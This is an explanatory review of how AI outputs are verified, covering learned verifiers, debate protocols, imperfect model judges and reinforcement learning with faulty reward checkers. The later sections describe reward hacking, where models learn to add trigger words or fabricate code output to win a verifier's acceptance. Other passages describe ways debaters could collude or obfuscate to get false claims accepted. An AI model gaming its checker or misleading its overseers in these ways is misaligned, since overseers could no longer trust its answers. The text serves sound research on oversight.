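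Many training methods used in practice are not proven to come close to the best model in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore propose a weaker standard that requires the delivered model's loss to be at most ε above the average loss of a named training algorithm. A client who would have been satisfied with that algorithm's result gives up little by accepting this standard.

Both standards define correctness by the client's labels. If a fallible judge supplied those labels, the "best" model would be the one that best predicts them, including the mistaken ones.

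### Learning to check reasoning steps

A problem can have many correct step-by-step solutions, and the programs that check them are often models trained on examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples this training takes. The verifier in the paper reads the problem and the steps so far, and answers yes or no to the latest step. It accepts a solution if it answers yes to every step, and otherwise reports the first step it rejected. The learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is assumed to be always right.

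A *simple verifier* only has to work on solutions like the ones in its training data. The learner sees random solutions in which an expert has marked the first wrong step, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the marks. A candidate that errs on at least a share ε of solutions agrees with m random marks with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, as in the zero-failure rule. With |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| times as large. To keep it below δ, the learner needs

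m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, with ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, this is about 1,680 solutions, compared with 299 to test a single verifier.

The guarantee fails once a model uses the verifier's feedback. If the verifier rejects the fourth step, the model can change that step and try again until the whole solution passes. That solution no longer comes from the distribution the verifier was trained on, and it may have passed because the model found a kind of error the verifier misses.

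A *trustable verifier* must meet a stricter standard by rejecting every faulty solution, including kinds it has never seen, on all but a share ε of problems. The learner now needs gold-standard solutions, and the number per problem matters greatly. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, any step that departs from them is wrong. The learner can then create its own examples of errors, and the formula above still holds, where m is now the number of problems.

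This approach replaces the set of acceptable solutions with a list, so a valid solution that isn't on the list counts as faulty. In the extreme case of one gold solution per problem and a small set of possible steps, learning the verifier is as hard as learning a solver. Balcan and colleagues point out that a program could use such a verifier to solve the problem by trying every possible next step until the verifier accepts one.

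If problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, it never sees a faulty one. It can still avoid accepting faulty solutions if it accepts only those that every candidate verifier consistent with the data accepts, because the perfect verifier is always among those candidates. But the learner needs many examples before it accepts most correct solutions. The proof requires about (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε) examples for it to accept at least a share 1 − η of them on most problems. With the same numbers as before and η = 10 percent, that is about 693 million examples instead of 1,680.

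This dependence on |H| is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose the possible solutions fall into |H| groups, exactly one group is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different group. A correct solution rules out only the candidate that rejects its group, so the learner has to work through the groups almost one by one.

More structure among the candidates can remove the problem. If each candidate allows a different subset of the same 20 axioms, there are about a million candidates, but the learner can allow only the axioms it has seen in correct solutions. The number of examples it needs then grows with the number of axioms instead of the number of candidates.

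### One false acceptance can save many false rejections

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that solutions come from a fixed distribution and let them arrive in any sequence, even one that depends on the verifier's earlier answers. After each solution, an expert reveals the first wrong step, if there is one, and the verifier updates. The verifier makes a *soundness mistake* if it places the first error too late or misses it, and a *completeness mistake* if it places the error too early or reports one in a correct solution.

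If the verifier may both accept wrong steps (soundness mistakes) and reject correct ones, it can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the verifier makes at most about log₂ |H| mistakes, where H is the initial set of candidates. For a million candidates, that is about 20. A verifier that may never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. In the worst case, each false rejection eliminates only one candidate, so the verifier makes |H| − 1 mistakes.

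The worst case resembles the earlier one. Each candidate rejects exactly one solution, and no two candidates reject the same one. The cautious verifier has to reject every solution because any of them might be the faulty one, so it is wrong nearly every time. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every solution until that mistake identifies the right candidate, after which it makes no more mistakes.

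For a million candidates, Balcan and colleagues' general bound on the total number of false acceptances and false rejections is 999,999 if no false acceptances (soundness mistakes) are allowed, 1,413 if one is allowed, and 181 if two are. Whether it is worth allowing one false acceptance to avoid more than 998,000 false rejections depends on the consequences of that acceptance. It probably is for a wrong line in a practice proof, but it may not be for a wrong drug dose.

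When a model builds its solution step by step with a verifier's help, soundness mistakes (false acceptances) usually do more damage than false rejections. After a false rejection, the model can propose another step, but after a false acceptance it continues from an error. Suppose a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, so its chance of a fully correct solution is about one in a million. With a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts per step, the chance rises to 98 percent. This assumes that every correct partial solution can still be completed correctly. A verifier that checks only whether each step is valid would also accept valid steps that don't lead to a solution.

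The verifier also has to learn from the solutions the model produces in response to the verifier's own decisions. Balcan and colleagues prove that learning only from records of the model working with an expert can increase the rate of soundness mistakes by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. A single false rejection by the new verifier may lead the model to make a kind of error that never appeared in the records.

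For real judge models, these results are more useful for comparison than for calculating how many marked solutions are needed. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters is one of about 2^(16 billion) candidates. Even the logarithmic formula would then require more than a trillion marked solutions at ε = 1 percent, far more than anyone collects. The theory also assumes that one candidate is perfect and that the expert never errs.

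### Debate over fallible human judgments

There may be no infallible expert to check a research summary. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this case in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*. They built on a 2018 proposal by Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

They treat the task as a procedure of T steps that people could carry out given enough time. At some steps, a person answers a yes-or-no question. For example, a procedure for reviewing 1,000 drug trials might have a person judge whether each trial shows a benefit, and then combine the answers. People disagree, so each question has a probability of "yes" instead of a right answer. The correct conclusion is the one the full procedure would reach with high probability if people answered every question.

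The first debater writes out the whole procedure and states the probability of "yes" for each question. The second debater can object to one step. The verifier checks only that step, and if it is a question for people, she asks it many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability. The first debater loses if the two differ by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise the second debater loses. Both debaters contribute to the random numbers that turn probabilities into answers, so neither can choose the outcome.

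An honest first debater whose steps are all right wins against any objection. If the first debater's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by carrying out the procedure too. Soundness therefore requires an opponent able and willing to find the error, and two debaters that colluded could get a false conclusion accepted.

The protocol is called doubly efficient because the work stays manageable for both the honest debater and the verifier. The honest debater's work is somewhat more than that of carrying out the T steps once, multiplied by a factor for estimating the probabilities. The number of human answers the verifier needs depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors, and doesn't grow with T. The protocol requires a constant K such that shifting every stated probability by at most η changes the probability of the conclusion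 by at most Kη.

If the conclusion's probability may shift by at most 0.1 and K = 5, the verifier must detect errors of 0.02 in a single stated probability. That takes about 2,500 human answers for a margin of two standard deviations. For K = 50, it takes about 250,000, because the number grows in proportion to K². A majority vote in which most trials clearly point the same way has a small K. A conclusion that needs all 1,000 answers to be "yes" can have a K close to 1,000, which makes the check useless in practice.

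The protocol's main weakness is that the honest debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. For a larger problem, debaters can split a claim into parts, pick one part to dispute, split that again, and continue until a person can check what remains. But as Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible parts that its opponent knows one must be false but can't find it. For example, the claim that a huge number has no divisor in a certain range splits into claims about 1,000 smaller ranges. Finding the false one may take more computation than either debater has.

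In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate* in response. The *prover* splits its claim into parts, and the *estimator* gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks one part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part alone. In the divisor example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 parts a probability of 99.9 percent without knowing which part is false. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is clearly wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the divisor is.

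The same tactic could hurt an honest prover, since an estimator could cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The guarantee therefore requires a *stable* argument to exist, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If there is one, the honest prover can win, and an honest estimator needs only computing power comparable to the prover's. An honest prover may still lose when defending a true claim if every known argument for it is fragile. Nobody knows how many of the claims people care about have stable arguments.

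Both protocols can tolerate random disagreement among people, but they can't correct an error that most people share. If most readers misread the same kind of trial, the procedure's "correct" conclusion includes that mistake.

### What replaces the fixed target

The approaches differ in which of the three lost assumptions they restore and in their limitations. Interactive proofs come closest to the certainty of the fixed-target theorems, but they work only for formal claims. Debate covers the widest range of tasks, but it treats people's usual answers as the truth.

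| Approach | In place of a test that every good output passes | In place of distance from the target | In place of a gap calculated from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace verification | Tests that every state in the set passes | Probability of failing an ideal test for the set | A gap calculated for states outside the set |
| Interactive proofs | At least one convincing strategy for every true claim | None, because a claim is either true or false | A proved limit on false acceptance for every strategy |
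| PAC verification | A protocol in which an honest company succeeds with probability 1 − δ | Extra loss compared with the best model in a class, or with a named algorithm | The client's own labeled examples, at least on the order of √d/ε² for the first standard |
| Learned verifiers | Agreement with an expert or with gold-standard solutions | Share of solutions or problems on which the verifier errs, or its number of mistakes | Training examples, and the assumption that one candidate is perfect |
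| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater whose steps survive any objection | Difference between the stated and actual probability of a human "yes" | The constant K, and on the order of K² human answers |
| Prover–estimator debate | An honest prover with a stable argument | Error in the estimated probability of one part of the argument | The stability of the argument, and an estimator about as powerful as the prover |

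## Experiments on selecting answers with imperfect verifiers

Few real verifiers meet the conditions of these theorems, so researchers also measure how well imperfect verifiers work in practice. In the usual experiment, a model answers the same question N times, a verifier picks one of the answers, and the researchers compare it with a known correct answer. Developers also sample and select answers this way to build more accurate systems, since a model that is usually wrong may still be right once in ten attempts. The verifier needs to find only one good answer per question, whereas the tax reviewer has to judge a whole batch.

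### The precision ceiling

Iyengar derives the probability that the chosen answer is correct. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it is a = τp. The verifier accepts an attempt, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). If the verifier accepts several attempts, the system submits one at random, and if it accepts none, the system fails.

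The verifier accepts at least one of N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s. The probability of success is therefore

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, this levels off at a/s, the *precision ceiling*. For p = 0.27, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.243 and s is 0.316, so the ceiling is about 77 percent. Ten attempts give about 75 percent, although at least one of the ten is correct 96 percent of the time. Further attempts would add less than two points in total, because the verifier would accept correct and wrong answers from them in the same proportion as before.

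The observation comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They point out that a formal proof checker has no such ceiling, because it never accepts a wrong proof. False rejections matter less than false acceptances, since the system can try again.

Dividing a and s by τ shows that the ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio f/τ. A stricter verifier with τ = 0.5 and f = 0.02 rejects half the correct answers, but it raises the ceiling to 90 percent. With ten attempts it reaches 72 percent, slightly less than the lenient verifier, because it often accepts none of them. With thirty attempts it reaches almost 90 percent.

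The best strictness therefore depends on how many attempts the system can make. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a language model judging the proposed repairs. With one attempt per problem, the verifier lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because it rejected correct repairs and the system had no other attempts to use instead. Using no verifier worked best with one attempt, a lenient verifier with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

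*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the gap between a selection method and the best possible one is determined by how often a correct answer is among the candidates and by the verifier's ROC curve, which gives its τ at each level of f. With many attempts, performance depends on the strict end of that curve, where f is close to zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite a proof that performance with many attempts cannot be predicted from measurements with few.

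### Hard problems

The value p = 0.27 is the average rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH benchmark. At the measured solve rates, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 61 percent of the 128 problems. The figure would be 96 percent if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of them.

When the model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, at most 8 percent of the answers the lenient verifier accepts are correct. Extra attempts at such a problem mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong answer.

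With thousands of attempts per problem, the model produces at least one correct answer for 98 percent of the MATH problems. But the accuracy of majority voting, which submits the most common answer, stays near 43 percent. If the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, taking more samples makes majority voting less likely to choose the right answer.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes on code generation. For each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they had models write at least 200 programs. They used the benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to determine which programs were really correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It converted decimals to whole numbers first, and passed because the original tests contained only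 whole numbers.

Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be correct. At that ratio of harm to benefit, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so programs accepted later were mostly for hard tasks and were more often wrong. At lower ratios, the best limit varied widely between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

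When many problems share one budget, a failed attempt is a reason to move on to another problem, because it suggests that the first one is hard. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that a system solves more problems if it tries each unsolved problem once per round than if it stays with each problem until it succeeds. This also holds for an imperfect verifier if its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1, meaning the discrimination gap is positive.

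### Stronger models and the same tests

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar used their data and found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

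Both can be true because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and f is 1.5 percent, then 12 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. If the strong model is right 90 percent of the time and f is 31 percent, only 3 percent of its accepted programs are wrong.

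Model judges show a similar pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without a reference answer rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. An estimate of f from an older, weaker model may therefore be much too low for a newer, stronger one.

Adjusting the threshold can help with verifiers that give a score, but a set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared answers from two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed.

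### Asking the verifier again

A judge may accept an answer on one call and reject it on the next. A majority vote over repeated calls can reduce this randomness. Lu proves that the majority of an odd number of calls, N, is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18) if the calls are independent and each call accepts with probability at least 2/3 when it should accept and at most 1/3 when it should reject.

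The 18 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on random fluctuations. For the majority to be wrong, the share of accepting calls must differ from its expected value by at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The inequality puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−2N(1/6)²) = e^(−N/18), so 83 calls are enough to keep the probability of error below 1 percent. With nine calls, the formula guarantees only that this probability is at most 61 percent, though an exact calculation for the worst case gives 14 percent.

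The condition on single calls is strong. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer on 75 percent of calls, a majority vote over many calls will accept it almost every time. Lu notes that correlated calls to a model judge don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, and that repeated agreement is no evidence that the judge meets them.

Iyengar analyzes the correlated case by giving each answer its own acceptance probability, q. Voting over many calls moves this probability toward 1 if q is above one half and toward 0 if it is below. The precision ceiling depends on f/τ, so voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

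Suppose that judges have a 75 percent chance of accepting each of 60 percent of the wrong answers on any call, and a 5 percent chance of accepting each of the rest. The rate of accepting wrong answers, f, is then 0.47 for a single call and 0.60 for a vote over many calls. If the judges always accept 90 percent of correct answers and always reject the other 10 percent, the rate of accepting correct answers, τ, is 0.9 with or without voting. When a share p = 0.4 of the answers are correct, voting then lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 56 to 50 percent. But if each correct answer has a 60 percent chance of passing on any call, voting raises τ from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling from 46 to 53 percent.

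Iyengar then examined verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, drawing a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 and for correct answers from 0.931 to 0.955. The relative increase was about 5 percent for wrong answers and 3 percent for correct ones, so the condition for a lower ceiling holds on the pooled data.

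The harm was negligible, however. The average ceiling across problems stayed at about 0.72, and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. In practice, the eight extra calls per answer achieved nothing. Voting cannot help with the third of wrong answers that at least six of the eight judges accept.

Combining the same judges worked better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7 percent. With 64 attempts per question, the success rate rose by 4.8 points. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports gains from repeated evaluation, finer scoring scales and separate criteria on long tasks such as robotics and code execution. Repetition therefore helps only when the typical wrong answer doesn't fool most of the judges.

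### Nine judges and about two votes

Using different models as judges should make their errors more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much it does, and is the source of the often-repeated claim that nine judges amount to about two votes. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

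The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges with average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

The share of judges who are wrong therefore varies from item to item about as much as it would with two independent judges. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

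The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Across all items, the majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent in Kohli's simulation of independent judges.

The best single judge was right on 71.8 percent of items, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But finding the best judge requires labels. The average judge in the main test was right on only 67.5 percent, so someone without labels would do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

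People's disagreement about many of these items probably explains only a small part of the result. It could contribute because judges who share a reasonable minority view count as sharing an error. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed, it was 1.99.

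Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem either, since the three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of judges to 1.94. Weighting the votes helped little, as the best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent judges. Gupta and Joshi say this point is still disputed, because another study got better results from a method that models the correlations between judges.

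Kohli's tasks all have short, fixed answers, and Kohli cautions that the correlations may differ for open-ended writing or code review. The "two votes" figure is therefore for this panel on these tasks, not for model judges in general.

### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score instead of counting votes. In Iyengar's tests on MATH-500, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score had a success rate of 86 to 93 percent, compared with about 81 percent for using model judges to accept or reject answers. On GPQA, Weaver's success rate was about 43 percent, lower than the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge call.

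When the highest-scoring answer is chosen from many attempts, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. This limit differs from the one for choosing at random among accepted answers. A verifier that is accurate on most answers can still lead to frequent wrong choices if a few wrong answers get top scores.

Weaver also sometimes fails to select a correct answer that is among the candidates. In curves fitted to results for an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level exam questions, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate approaches about 99 percent as more candidates are sampled. Weaver's success rate levels off at about 84 percent, and that of majority voting at about 72 percent. These limits are extrapolations, so they are less reliable than the measured success rates.

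Since no selection method was best everywhere, Iyengar proposes using a small labeled pilot to choose one. A researcher fits the success formula to the pilot, then uses the fitted formula to decide how many attempts to draw, from which models, and how often to call the verifier. On new problems from the same benchmarks, at least one version of this approach came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

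### Letting the verifier ask questions

A verifier may catch more errors if it can question the model, as in an interactive proof. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests this with pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions. One model picks an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the first model can defend its answer or change it. If the verifier has not accepted an answer within 12 of its turns, the answer counts as rejected.

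Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the first model never changed it. The table shows how often answers met both conditions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. τ and f can be calculated from the other figures.

| Questions | Answering model / verifier | Accepted unchanged | Correct among these | Correct among the rest | τ | f |
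|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
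| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 0.67 | 0.39 |

On GPQA Diamond, accepted answers were more often correct for every pair, but Haiku accepted about half of Sonnet's wrong answers. In the earlier experiment, where Sonnet was assigned wrong answers to defend, Haiku accepted only 12 of 198. The instructions may have differed, but the contrast is also likely because a model's own mistakes come on questions that are hard for it, and it believes its arguments for them. Those mistakes may therefore be harder to catch than errors it is told to defend.

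Flash-Lite failed to accept about 8 of 11 wrong answers but only 78 of 187 correct ones. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that it rejected correct and wrong answers at about the same rate, because 90.7 percent of the answers it did not accept were correct. But that percentage is high because Gemini was rarely wrong, so it doesn't show that the two rates were similar. With only 11 wrong answers, though, Flash-Lite's f is very uncertain.

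On Humanity's Last Exam, the verdicts of the two all-Claude pairs were close to chance. Haiku's were slightly worse than chance because it accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted ones it could not evaluate at all. The stronger pair's verdicts were still informative, so the failure depends on the models as well as the questions.

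A simpler method, checking whether Sonnet gave the same answer eight times, did about as well on GPQA Diamond as questioning by Haiku. All eight answers agreed on 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were correct. Questioning by Haiku took about three calls instead of eight, but the answers it accepted were less accurate. The two methods caught partly different errors. On the 54 percent of questions where both indicated high confidence, 96.3 percent of the answers were correct.

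These results assume a model that defends the answer it considers best. Sedoc and colleagues say a model trying to mislead the verifier could defeat the method.

### Tasks without an answer key

Every result in this section depends on labels that were not available to the verifier. The mistakes in the HumanEval programs were found only because other researchers had written many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues point out that these mistakes would have gone undetected if the original tests had been both the verifier and the measure of correctness. A reviewer of research summaries usually has this problem, because the verifier is the only measure of correctness available.

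Without labels, the reviewer can observe how often the verifier accepts an answer but cannot determine the precision ceiling from that rate. A verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 31.6 percent of attempts from the model with p = 0.27. A verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.285 accepts the same share from a model with p = 0.05. The ceiling is 77 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second. The table shows the same problem in real data, where Sonnet accepted 67 percent of Opus's answers on Humanity's Last Exam but could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

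Agreement between judges is also ambiguous, since judges can agree because an answer is right or because they make the same mistake. Sedoc and colleagues detected the collapse of their signal on Humanity's Last Exam by comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the rest. This comparison requires knowing the correct answers, although they describe the collapse as a warning that requires no ground truth.

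Error rates measured on benchmarks also may not hold for other work. Iyengar's method assumes that the problems and models in the pilot resemble those the system will be used with later. In a test on 175 software agents, every forecast from a small pilot of the oldest agents was far too low for the newer ones. Moving from multiple-choice science questions to research summaries is a much larger change than moving from older to newer agents.

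Someone can still label a random sample of the answers that the verifier selected and estimate their precision directly, using the earlier methods for certifying an error rate. For summaries, this works only if the labelers notice what the verifier missed, such as a side effect that the summary leaves out.

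## Experiments in which the AI system adapts to its checker

In the experiments on selecting answers, the verifier did not affect how the model wrote them. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a common way to improve models at mathematics and programming, uses an automatic verifier to check the model's answers during training. The model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers, so the τ and f that a developer measured on the model's earlier answers may no longer apply.

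### The training loop

In each training step, the model answers a problem several times, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get a score. It then adjusts the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

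Suppose a share p of the answers are correct and the verifier's errors are *random*, meaning they depend only on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer receives an average reward of τ and a wrong one receives f, so the group's average is f + (τ − f)p. Subtracting this average gives a correct answer a mean score of (τ − f)(1 − p) and a wrong one −(τ − f)p. With a perfect verifier, these scores would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply both scores by the discrimination gap, τ − f, before the division by the standard deviation.

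Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude from this that if the gap is positive, random errors slow learning but don't prevent it. If the gap is zero, the model should not improve, and if it is negative, the model should get worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They gave the model eight attempts per problem and added artificial errors to the rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of new problems. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

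| τ | f | Gap | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory, but every run with errors ended below the run without them. The experiment was too short to show whether the runs with errors would catch up. Under the theory, they would not catch up if the developer penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, which is common practice.

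At a gap of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this. When the model is usually wrong and the verifier accepts only correct answers, accepted answers are rare and stand out from their group. For a problem the model solves 13 percent of the time, this makes the signal about 25 percent stronger than when the verifier accepts 70 percent of wrong answers.

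### Large random errors that did little harm

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0. Without reversals, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5 percent to a peak of 75.85 percent. With 40 percent of problems reversed, it still peaked at 72.02 percent. Training failed at 50 percent, where correct and wrong answers were equally likely to be rewarded (τ = f).

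Reversing 40 percent of questions gives τ = 0.6 and f = 0.4, so correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. The model also had no way to tell which questions were reversed. It saw at most about 19,200 questions in the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot, so it had little chance to memorize them.

The small loss of accuracy probably makes training look more tolerant of errors than it is. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent before declining, so most of the rise from 5 percent did not require a verifier that could recognize a correct answer.

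The model family's training data may also have included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, this model could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, the Qwen model improved clearly only when the rewards were correct.

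Other models tolerate fewer wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30 percent of questions, although the gap was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at, but usually fail to improve with them on other tasks.

Wrong answer keys are a different kind of error because the same wrong answer earns a reward every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that keys built from a model's mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10 percent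 of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

### False acceptances that the model can learn to trigger

A verifier's error is *systematic* if it depends on a feature of the answer, such as its format or wording. The model can then learn to produce or avoid that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, a task for which they had an exact verifier. They added one fault at a time to the verifier, trained two models for 500 steps, and tested them on 500 new sums with the exact verifier. Before training, the models were right on 20.6 and 16.2 percent of attempts.

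| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain word related to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

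The two words led to different results because the models learned different habits along with them. The models added the polite word to otherwise normal reasoning. The verifier accepted nearly everything, so nearly every answer earned the same reward and learning stalled. When the models learned the programming word, they also began to write code and make up its output instead of calculating. Each training step reinforced this habit, which produced wrong answers.

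To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues measured, before training, whether OLMo's answers containing a particular three-word phrase were better or worse than its other answers. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases associated with worse answers led to collapse. Phrases associated with better answers made accuracy level off below its normal value, even if the phrases were rare at first. Rare phrases associated with worse answers mostly disappeared during training and did no harm.

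Systematic false rejections did much less damage. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy improved after a delay. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of problem, the model can't learn to solve that kind of problem from it.

### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

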